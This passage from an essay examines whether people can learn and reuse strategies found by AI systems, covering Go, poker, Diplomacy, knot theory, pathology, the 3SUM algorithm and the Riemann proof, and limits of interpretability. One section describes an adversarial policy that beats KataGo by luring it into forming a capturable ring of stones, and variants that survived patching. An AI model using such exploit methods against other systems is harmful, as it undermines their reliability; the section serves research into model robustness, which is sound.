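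A 2026 match showed both kinds of learning. Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, faced KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points of territory, and won two of three games. KataGo played with some of its special handicap settings turned down. Lantz discussed the match with the Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*. In the second game, KataGo started one of the most complicated joseki (standard corner sequences), in which professionals still make errors. Morse says that Shin Jinseo played it perfectly because he had memorised KataGo's own answers.

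But Morse thinks the main lesson from AI was that a player can break off any joseki partway through if the rest of the board makes another move more valuable. That lesson is more general than the new patterns people expected to copy from the programs. Morse's view is one teacher's impression, though it fits the finding that professionals now leave known sequences sooner.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on opening moves. Beheim concentrated on the first two moves, which could miss changes in later play, because a player can open in a familiar way and still choose better moves afterward.

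### A strategy that works only against programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but lost to a novice on the research team. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

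Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, learned the strategy by studying records of these games. The project's page *Human games* lists the results. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but lost on points. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero, which the adversarial program had not trained against. In another game, Pelrine beat the server's program after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone.

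This is unusually clear evidence that a person can reuse a strategy learned from an AI system. Extra effort could explain some of the grandmasters' gains on AlphaZero's puzzles, but not a win against a superhuman Go program. Pelrine used the strategy in new positions against several opponents, and other people have since used it to beat more top programs. Wang and colleagues also looked inside KataGo and found a few channels in one layer that reacted differently to rings, but Pelrine learned the strategy from the game records.

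KataGo's developers then trained it on positions with rings, which stopped the original attack. With further training, the adversarial program found a slight variation of the attack and won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine also learned a later version of the attack and beat KataGo with it.

The ring strategy may have been easy to learn because it has a single aim and a shape that anyone can see on the board. Move 37 has neither. The ring strategy also exploits a weakness in Go programs, so it is of little use against people, who would notice the threat in time.

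### Poker and Diplomacy

In 2017 Libratus, a program developed by a team under Noam Brown, beat top professionals at a form of poker. At the end of each day, the team gave the players a record of every hand the program had held, including those it would normally have kept hidden. Even with full information about what the program had done, the players did not catch up within the competition.

Poker players did take one idea from Libratus, the overbet. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes bet many times the pot. Dharna and colleagues quote Brown as saying that good players had ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players, and that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

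A player who just starts betting more won't gain much. Suppose the pot holds *P* and a player bets *B*. The opponent has to pay *B* for a chance to win *P* + *B*. If a bluff always loses when the opponent calls, and the bettor's other hands always win, calling breaks even when the share of bluffs is

$$\frac{B}{P+2B}$$

The formula gives one bluff in every three bets when the bet equals the pot, and 10 in 21, or nearly half, when the bet is ten times the pot. Opponents will fold to someone who overbets only with strong hands, and someone who bluffs too often will lose to opponents who always call. The formula ignores later rounds of betting and hands of middling strength, but a person can use it at the table, unlike a program's full strategy.

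Brown also says that all professionals now train with programs. His account comes from an interview and includes no measurement of how much anyone improved.

People may decline to adopt a strategy even when they think it is better. Markus Zijlstra is an expert at Diplomacy, a board game in which players command the European powers before the First World War. He played against Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the game in which players may not talk. Diplodocus often gave up areas that people consider vital and seized others that were easier to defend. It once abandoned its whole homeland as England and still finished in a strong position.

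Zijlstra now plays a milder version of this and says it helped him keep up with the program for much of a tournament. He has not adopted the program's full opening for Germany, which stakes everything on one alliance. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

### Strategies turned into flowcharts

A group led by the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder tries to write down a program's strategy in a form people can follow. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, 2021) studied decisions in which people gather information before they act, such as comparing possible stops before a road trip. Gathering information takes time, so a good strategy must include a rule for when to stop. The researchers score a strategy by the expected value of the result minus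 the expected penalty for the time spent gathering information.

Suppose each look-up takes one point off the score. A strategy that finds a plan worth 30 points after ten look-ups scores 20. One that stops after three look-ups with a plan worth 27 points scores 24, so it is the better strategy even though its plan is worth less.

A program can learn a high-scoring strategy by trial and error, but people can't read the result. The group's method, AI-Interpret, takes many examples of what the strategy does and sorts them into clusters. It then searches for the largest set of clusters that a simple rule can describe accurately while still scoring well, and leaves out the rest. The rule is a combination of yes-or-no conditions, which the researchers present as a flowchart.

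In three large experiments, flowcharts significantly improved people's planning and decisions on three kinds of problem. In a fourth, they helped more than the usual training, in which people practise and are shown the right decision after each mistake. A written strategy can therefore teach people something that practice with feedback does not. AI-Interpret gets the flowcharts' rules from the strategy's choices, without examining activations, so an interpretability method that does examine them would have to teach people better than both flowcharts and practice.

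Someone can follow a flowchart without knowing why the procedure works. An experimenter could test whether people understand it by changing the problem, for instance by making each look-up much more expensive. People who understood the strategy should then stop earlier than they would by following the flowchart.

### Passing a strategy on

A strategy can outlast the program that found it only if the people who learn it can teach others. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), using chains of eight players. The players had to find a route of eight moves through a small network of points, and each move won or lost them a certain amount. Each player watched the previous player's route and then had 15 seconds to enter their own on the same network. In half the 1,600 chains, an algorithm took the second player's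 place.

People tend to dismiss routes that begin with a large loss, even when a larger gain follows. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency but made it about as good at the task as a person. On networks where the human tendency lowered scores, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the model predicted without the algorithm. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later players had no advantage.

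Nobody told the players whether they were watching a person or an algorithm. They copied more moves from routes with high scores. But when a person's route and an algorithm's route scored the same, they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's. In chains without an algorithm, they also copied less from people whose routes included large losses. They seem to have disliked the losses whether a person or an algorithm took them, much as Zijlstra disliked the risky opening.

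*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, which turned out differently. It used networks on which the best plan was to take three losses of 50 points and then collect 400 on each of the seven remaining moves. That plan earned 2,650 points, while avoiding losses could earn at most 2,000. The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs that had trained for about five minutes.

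From the second generation on, players saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves on a network, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. After doing this on four networks, they solved four new ones for the next generation to watch.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. People kept it to the last generation in nine of the 15 populations that started with programs. In the other six, people learned it from the programs but later generations lost it. On average, the last generation still scored 229 points more in populations that started with programs than in all-human ones.

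Several differences between the experiments could explain why the strategy lasted longer in the second. The strategy's advantage there was large and easy to see, whereas the algorithm in the first experiment was no better than a person overall. Players in the second experiment could also choose whom to learn from, and 87% chose the highest scorer.

A strategy is also more likely to survive in a group than in a chain. Suppose each learner has a 40% chance of picking up a strategy from someone who uses it. In a chain with one learner per generation, the chance that the strategy survives four generations is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If eight people all watch someone use it, the chance that at least one of them learns it is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%.

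In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, strategies died out when they were hard to pass on or when learners could not easily tell who was doing best. The researchers also had trouble finding a suitable strategy for the experiment, because in pilot studies people discovered simple strategies without help and failed to learn those that needed a long, exact series of moves. A strategy like AlphaGo's for choosing move 37 may be closer to the kind people failed to learn.

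Except when practising with a chosen player's moves, no player saw the same network twice, so those who succeeded on the final networks had learned more than a route. After watching others, almost 40% of learners in the populations that started with programs could describe the strategy in writing. One wrote, "Take a loss for the first three moves". But people can state an idea like this without being able to use it. In the first generation of the all-human populations, seven of 120 people wrote something similar, such as that you have to give up some points to gain some, but they scored no better than a loss-avoiding player could.

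It is less clear whether the successful players understood why the strategy worked. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed the roughly 9% of networks on which avoiding losses beat seeking them. A player who believed only that early losses were good could therefore do as well as one who knew that those losses led to the largest rewards. An experimenter could tell these players apart by adding networks in which early losses don't lead to large rewards. A player who understood the strategy should stop taking losses once the large rewards fail to appear, while one who had learned only that losses are good would continue.

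## Taking discoveries from AI in science and mathematics

Scientists and mathematicians can get a discovery from an AI system by extracting it from a model that does some task well, which is microscope AI in practice, or by asking a model to solve a problem and reading what it writes. Extraction usually gives them a clue that they still have to turn into knowledge, while a model's written answer can be a finished result that nobody understands.

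### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however someone pulls the loop around. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Another, the signature, is a whole number that comes from algebra.

In 2021 Davies and colleagues, in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, looked for a connection between the geometric and algebraic invariants of knots. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature, which is an algebraic invariant, from a list of its geometric invariants, and it did so with about 78% accuracy. This suggested a connection, but they couldn't tell from the accuracy what the connection was.

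The researchers then used attribution, which here means measuring how much the prediction changes when each input changes slightly. Three inputs mattered most, and a network trained on those three alone did about as well. These inputs describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. Two of them make up a complex number μ, for a loop around the tube, and the third is a number λ, for a loop along it. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If λ is 8 and μ is 1 + *i*, the ratio is 4 − 4*i* and the slope is 4. The signature tends to be about half the slope, so here it should be around 2.

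Their first conjecture was that the knot's volume limits the gap between the slope and twice the signature. It held on several large sets of knots, but the team then constructed knots that broke it. They repaired it with another geometric invariant, the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow the space around the knot gets. For every knot *K* of the relevant kind, they proved that

$$|2\sigma(K)-\mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\mathrm{vol}(K)}{\mathrm{inj}(K)^3}$$

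where σ is the signature and *c* is a constant.

Anyone can now use the theorem without the network. The mathematicians also understood the idea well enough to adapt it. In a companion paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, they obtained a sharper inequality by correcting the slope for certain short loops, and applied the result to other questions about knots.

The network only pointed to three inputs, and people found the formula, the counterexamples and the proof. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in a review that an ordinary statistical analysis would probably have been enough. If he is right, the case is stronger evidence that people can build on a clue than it is that they needed to study a network to get one.

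### A pattern that pathologists can score by eye

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn and colleagues trained a network on images of tumour tissue to predict how long patients would survive. Standard measures, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

To find the rest, the researchers cut the images into small patches and used a second network to group patches that looked alike. The amounts of each kind of patch in a patient's tissue explained 73–80% of the variation. The group most strongly linked to high-risk scores showed clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. This feature alone predicted survival well, and people could learn to recognise it with 87–95.5% accuracy.

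Two years later, *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, by L'Imperio and colleagues, tested whether pathologists could use the feature. The pathologists looked for it in 258 cases of colon cancer and agreed with each other about 90% of the time on whether it was widespread. Patients in whom it was widespread tended to die sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the usual risk factors.

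The work shows that the feature rises and falls with the first network's scores, as recent house moves did with the grades of the bank's network. It doesn't show that the first network computes anything about fat, because the groups came from a second network. This limitation matters less to a pathologist than it did to a refused borrower, since the feature can be checked directly against patients' outcomes. But the pathologists have learned to score the cue without knowing why tumour cells beside fat are a bad sign, so they have little basis for judging whether to trust it in a kind of tumour where it might fail.

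### Fragments of DNA in the blood

Goodfire's biomarker study began with Pleiades, Prima Mente's model for analyzing the loose DNA in a blood sample. Dying cells release this DNA in fragments typically about 167 base pairs long, because roughly that length wraps around one of the proteins that package DNA in the cell. Pleiades detected Alzheimer's disease mainly from the lengths of these fragments.

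The researchers checked the finding with a simpler classifier that didn't use the model, and it also worked on a separate group of patients. The second group matters because fragment lengths also depend on how a laboratory handles blood. If a clinic leaves samples standing, white blood cells burst and add long pieces of DNA, so a classifier could learn to tell clinics apart instead of patients. Success on the second group makes this less likely, though samples collected under one fixed protocol would be a stronger test.

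People learned from Pleiades what to measure. Software still does the classifying, and no doctor can judge fragment lengths by eye as a pathologist judges a slide. But biologists can now investigate which cells are dying and what is cutting their DNA, which would have been hard to do with only a score.

### A faster way to find three numbers

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method checks, for each pair, whether the number that would cancel it is on the list, which takes about *n*² steps. A related problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps. For decades nobody improved either exponent, and computer scientists came to assume that nobody could. They used these two assumptions to argue that many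 other problems were hard too.

Both assumptions are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) that an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some constructions in cryptography. The model instead developed an algorithm that solves both problems faster. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to the two researchers in September 2026, and their version lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

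For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 would save about 1% of the steps. The algorithm also has enormous overhead that the exponent doesn't reflect, which would outweigh the saving, so almost all of the algorithm's value is in the idea behind it.

Claude's algorithm is for computing selected answers in a table. Suppose *N* people each like some of *D* films, and someone wants to know how many films each pair of people on a list has in common. Comparing the pairs one at a time takes about *D* steps per pair. A fast method of multiplying matrices fills in the whole table of *N*² answers at once. If there are 100 films and the list contains *N*²/√*D* pairs, comparing them one at a time takes about 10*N*² steps, while filling in the whole table takes at least *N*². Claude's algorithm uses the fast method but skips the work needed only for the unwanted answers.

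It isn't obvious that much can be skipped, because fast methods mix many answers together. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, give the clearest account of why it can. Their starting point is an identity that Arnold Schönhage found in 1981:

$$p_1q_1+p_2q_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(s+p_j)(y_j+q_j)+(t-p_j)\,y_j\big]-(s+t)\sum_{j=1}^{3}y_j$$

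with *p*₃ = 0 and *q*₃ = −*q*₁ − *q*₂. Let the *p*s be 2 and 3 and the *q*s 4 and 5, so that the left-hand side is 8 + 15 = 23. If *s*, *t* and every *y* are 1, the three brackets come to 14, 22 and −7, which add up to 29, and subtracting 2 × 3 leaves 23.

This rule uses seven multiplications where two would do, but *s*, *t* and the *y*s cancel whatever their values, so they can hold numbers needed for other answers. Karingula and Lovett arrange the calculation so that each of the six products in the brackets is used in *k* different answers, and only the seventh is used in just one. Each answer then takes an average of 1 + 6/*k* multiplications. With *k* = 81, the smallest value they use, that is about 1.07 instead of 2. The algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to smaller blocks of the table. If an answer isn't needed, the product used only for that answer can be skipped, and each shared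 product that remains is used in many of the answers that are needed.

### What people did with Claude's proof

Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept the core of the algorithm but changed its numerical settings and presentation. They dropped the method Claude had invented for turning the two problems into questions about a table, because researchers had already published reductions that did this. Those researchers had meant the reductions as evidence that the table problem was hard, because anyone who solved it quickly could also solve 3SUM quickly. Once Claude's algorithm solved the table problem quickly, the same reductions gave fast algorithms for the two original problems.

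They also showed that the method works without random choices when the inputs are whole numbers. They extended it to questions that arrive one at a time, after some preparation, and used this to refute three further conjectures. They wrote it up for readers outside the specialty, leaving out the field's technical language and several slightly faster but much more complicated versions. Anthropic used a model to check the main results in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, only after they had finished.

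The two were unusually well prepared because, before Claude's result, they had tried to prune fast multiplication in a similar way, starting from other identities, and had failed. They can now explain that the pruning works because Schönhage's identity is sparse and its products overlap in a convenient pattern. But they list as an open question whether any other identity could be used in the same way, and say that if none can, it would be interesting to know why.

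Other researchers soon extended the method. Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to $D \leq N^{0.172}$ and lossless reductions*, replaced the identity with another of Schönhage's and tightened the reductions, which lowered the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945. According to Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, Karingula and Lovett had cut the explanation of the central step from about 18 pages to seven.

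Chan and colleagues then found a solution to 3SUM, about five pages long, that keeps the efficiency without using matrices. They write each number in binary and treat it as the set of positions that hold a 1. For example, 5 is 101 and 2 is 010. These sets have no position in common, so the sum, 7 or 111, is the two sets combined. This fails for 5 and 1, because adding them produces a carry. The algorithm therefore scrambles the numbers at random while preserving sums, and repeats this until the target pair has probably added without a carry at least once. It does the calculations for all the small sets once, in advance. Each query then needs only the larger sets contained in the query's own set.

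This version also gave a faster algorithm for finding five numbers, or any larger odd number of them, that add up to a target. The original could not do this, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had named it as an open problem. Adapting a method in this way is the highest of the four levels of reuse.

But these researchers had help from AI systems. Chan and colleagues disclose that they obtained their results with ChatGPT, then rewrote the complicated proofs from scratch and simplified them. Karingula and Lovett used a swarm of AI agents, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had Claude's help with writing and checking. This makes it hard to establish strategy reuse, in the sense of applying a method without the system's help. The rewritten proofs are good evidence that these researchers understand the method, but weaker evidence that they could have extended it themselves.

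Chan and colleagues also report that specialists had known the trick with small and large sets since 2010, though for a different purpose. Experts in hashing, the technique behind the scrambling, might have worked out the rest. But the four researchers say they would not have seriously tried this approach to 3SUM without the more complicated solution. So part of what they learned from Claude's proof was that this kind of approach would work on the problem, and a person can learn that from a proof without following its details.

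### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, specifies where a certain function can equal zero, and the locations of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which also cover a broader version of the hypothesis.

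A day later the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had full confidence in the proof. They could be so quick because nobody has to follow an argument to check it in Lean. A person has to confirm that the final statement, with its definitions, is the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checks each step of the proof.

Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that no human had read it through as of 30 November, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published no explanation to go with the code. He first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke and put the length at 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.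 Alpöge also said that he couldn't have produced anything readable and that most of the material would probably turn out to be unnecessary. If he is right, the long proof may contain a much shorter one.

People may learn less from Claude's Riemann proof than they hoped. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, and compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. Zador is not a mathematician and mapped the proof automatically, so this is only a first impression. A proof built from familiar parts could still combine them in a way worth learning, as the 3SUM algorithm did.

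Human experts can understand some AI proofs of big results. When Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered the proof of that hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already worked out how the proof works. One mathematician called its implications "staggering".

Some philosophers would not call the November result a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people must be able to share a proof and gain understanding from it. But mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold without that assumption. Someone who works on prime numbers can use those theorems today without reading the code, but they can't apply the method behind the result to a related problem.

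The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. McBurnett quotes him on the last stage of digestion, when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Researchers got the 3SUM result much of the way to that stage in six weeks. They started with a proof that two specialists could follow and a method they had half expected, and nobody working on the Riemann proof has either advantage.

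### Why a conference asks for videos

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their results. Every paper for its 2027 meeting must come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the result. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the changes by noting that people can now use AI tools to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. A conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions doesn't help them do that. The organisers also feared receiving too many papers. They had received about 800 in each of the two previous years and thought 1,200 to 1,600 likely this time. STOC's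 public list has 1,665 submissions, even though the new rules limit each author to five.

The organisers allow authors and reviewers to use AI and ask everyone to disclose how they used it. Authors may use it to prepare their slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human presenter. They also say the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding and cover the intuition behind the proofs and the main difficulties as well as the results. Reviewers mainly judge the paper, but they may reject even a technically strong one because of a poor talk.

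A video is a better test of an author's understanding than a signature on a paper, but the author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with questions. Explaining a method also doesn't show that the author can use it. In the experiment on passing strategies from person to person, some players wrote down roughly the right idea but scored no better. To find out whether an author can use a method, a reviewer would have to change the problem and ask the author what happens to the proof.

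### Checked results and reusable ideas

At least one repository of papers already records whether a result has been checked separately from whether people understand it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared there in October. It gives a way to decide whether a logical formula of a certain kind can be made true, and it is much faster than researchers had thought possible. Lean has verified the result, but the paper's page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

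Even on a single problem, the best result and the most instructive one can differ. Chan and colleagues mention a website where people post ever faster algorithms for 3SUM. By late October, the fastest had an exponent near 1.921 and had also been verified in Lean, but no person had written an explanation of it. Chan and colleagues' own algorithm is slower, with an exponent of 1.965. Someone who only wants the lowest exponent should use the website's algorithm, but a student who wants to attack a new problem would learn more from the slower one.

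People can also reuse an idea before anyone has a correct result. The first conjecture about knots was false, but it led mathematicians to the natural slope and then to a theorem. Pathologists have a cue that works, though they have no explanation for it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had much of the right approach to fast multiplication before they had an algorithm.

Showing that a result is correct takes different evidence from showing that people can reuse the idea behind it. Lean can check a proof even if nobody understands it. To find out whether people have learned the idea, someone would have to give them a related problem to solve without the AI. Nobody has yet done that with the 3SUM method.

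## Obstacles inside the network

People can learn a strategy from a network only if the network contains one short enough to state. The network that learned modular addition contained such a strategy, but nobody knows how typical that is. A network can do a task very well in a way that no short description captures, or that current methods can't separate from the rest of its computation.

### Three features in two neurons

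Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions chess, and whether it contains a date. It has too few neurons to give each feature its own, but it can treat the two activations as coordinates on a plane and give each feature a direction 120° from the other two. French is (1, 0), chess is (−0.5, 0.87) and a date is (−0.5, −0.87).

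To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's coordinates, adds the results, and treats any negative total as zero. A French text with no chess and no date produces the activations (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, which become zero, so all three readings are correct. A French text about chess produces (0.5, 0.87), and the next layer reads French and chess at half strength. If the text also contains a date, the three directions cancel to (0, 0), and the next layer can't detect any of the three features.

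This is superposition, and it works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, about 99% of the texts with any of them have only one. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) studies small networks of this kind, which turn an input *x* into

$$x' = \phi(W^{T}Wx)$$

where the columns of *W* are the directions and φ can be the step that removes negative values. A step of this kind is what lets the network benefit from storing extra features.

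It is hard to understand the network by studying its neurons one at a time. For example, the first neuron has the value −0.5 both for a text about chess and for a text with a date. If the network followed a rule about chess, nobody could find it by looking at that neuron alone.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually respond by using sparse autoencoders to search for directions instead of relying on neurons. To see how much the autoencoders miss, they replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. They use the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

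Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives the figures for an autoencoder with 16,384 features. The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the reconstruction, and 12.44 when researchers wipe out the activations. The usual score is the share of the damage that the reconstruction avoids:

$$\frac{12.44-3.05}{12.44-2.94}\approx 0.99$$

That looks almost perfect because the comparison is with a model that no longer works. Its loss of 12.44 is about what random guessing from the whole vocabulary would give.

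In 2024 the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq argued for a harsher scale, based on how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as badly as the model with an autoencoder inserted. He estimated that inserting a leading autoencoder usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The best result he knew of was for GPT-4, with an autoencoder of 16 million features. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) also puts that result at 10% of the original computation. These figures are for a single layer. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

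Other researchers agreed that the usual scores were misleading, but replied that the conversion to computation is hard to do well and that an autoencoder can be useful despite the loss. The loss also doesn't show which information is missing. Many words are easy to predict, so a model could lose most of its information about chess endgames and predict text only slightly worse on average.

More recent figures measure something different, so they don't directly show whether Bushnaq's estimate still holds. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variation in activations their autoencoders reproduced. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a few enormous activations make a single direction account for 70–99.9% of the variation, so an autoencoder can score high by reproducing that direction and little else. Their autoencoder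 for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96% of all the variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the share missed was 12–33%.

Their autoencoders were small, with at most 32,768 features, and larger ones should miss less. But *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* fitted a curve to the error of increasingly large autoencoders on one layer of a Gemma model, and the curve levels off with 18.6% of the variation still missing. A simple linear function of the activations can predict much of the missing part, so it isn't just noise.

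Autoencoders also find different features each time researchers train them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in a second training run. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, in the models with this problem 73–99.5% of the top 50 recurred. Across all features, however, the share that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%. So someone who infers a strategy from a list of features can't assume another run would produce the same list.

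Some of this comes from the tools. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests an autoencoder on a network built so that researchers know its true features, and gives the autoencoder exactly as many features as it needs. The features it found had an average similarity of only 0.37–0.47 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer's calculation instead of rebuilding its output, did better on every measure. So a network can contain a tidy set of features that a standard method mostly fails to find. Features may also be spread over several layers, which is why McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained some of the tools in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) on several layers at once.

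Someone who wants to learn a strategy from a network doesn't need a complete list of what the network represents. Schut and colleagues found individual chess concepts without first separating everything else AlphaZero represents. Superposition is a much more serious obstacle to explaining a whole model than to extracting one idea from it.

### Thousands of small rules

Even if researchers had a perfect list of a network's features, what the network does with them might not be useful to a person. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. They found that, for each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for Llama 3 8B to get the answers right. That is about 3,200 neurons for subtraction and another, partly overlapping set for addition.

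They could match 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Such rules could produce an answer in combination. Suppose one neuron boosts the numbers from 150 to 180, another boosts 140 to 160, and a third boosts numbers ending in 8. Each boosts many wrong answers, but 158 is the only number that all three boost.

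The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell more on problems where the rule applied, by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, but other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons for the rules that applied to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number for rules that didn't apply.

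On average, more rule-following neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But together, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

If researchers described all 3,200 subtraction neurons perfectly, the explanation would be faithful, and they could use it to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes. But a person who wanted to subtract this way would have to check 3,200 conditions and add up the votes. At one second per condition, that would take about 53 minutes, and the answer might still be wrong. The method as a whole would be useless to someone who can do schoolbook subtraction, though they could reuse a few of its rules as checks, for instance that an even number minus an even number is even.

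This is a problem for strategy reuse if superhuman systems work the same way. A program might outplay any person by combining thousands of weak rules, with no central idea that a coach could explain. Nikankin and colleagues cite research suggesting that a language model trained to predict legal moves in a board game also relies on many heuristics.

But a collection of rules can look more disorderly than it is. The researchers chose the types of rule themselves, and they acknowledge that people may impose their own categories on a model. Multiplication modulo a number also looked disorderly until a researcher arranged the numbers by their exponents. Many of the arithmetic rules might belong to a simpler scheme, in which some narrow down the size of the answer and others determine its last digit. The models in the study also processed a number such as 226 as a single symbol, whereas schoolbook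 methods work on separate digits. A model that processes digits one at a time might learn something closer to those methods.

A person also doesn't need to copy every rule. The flowcharts made by Lieder's group leave out whatever a simple rule can't describe, and people still make better decisions with them. Researchers have to measure how much performance a short version would lose on each task.

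### Several explanations for one network

People who speak of "the strategy" a network has learned assume there is only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption on networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

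A person can state XOR in several ways, such as "at least one is true, but not both" or "the first is true and the second false, or the other way round". The researchers looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, all with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to interpret each part's neurons as steps in a logical formula and found 45,543 in total, an average of about 536 per part.

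They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas and looking for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate steps. When they swapped activations, the network responded exactly as each formula predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for both formulas.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four brought no further reduction. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation by this method.

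Language models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) returned to GPT-2's task of choosing the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each got every answer right when it ran alone. The researchers conclude that a circuit should count as one valid mechanism for a task rather than the only one.

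When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about as good as guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit remained. The two circuits therefore aren't simply backups for each other. Running a circuit alone shows what that part of the network can do, which may differ from what it does when the rest is active.

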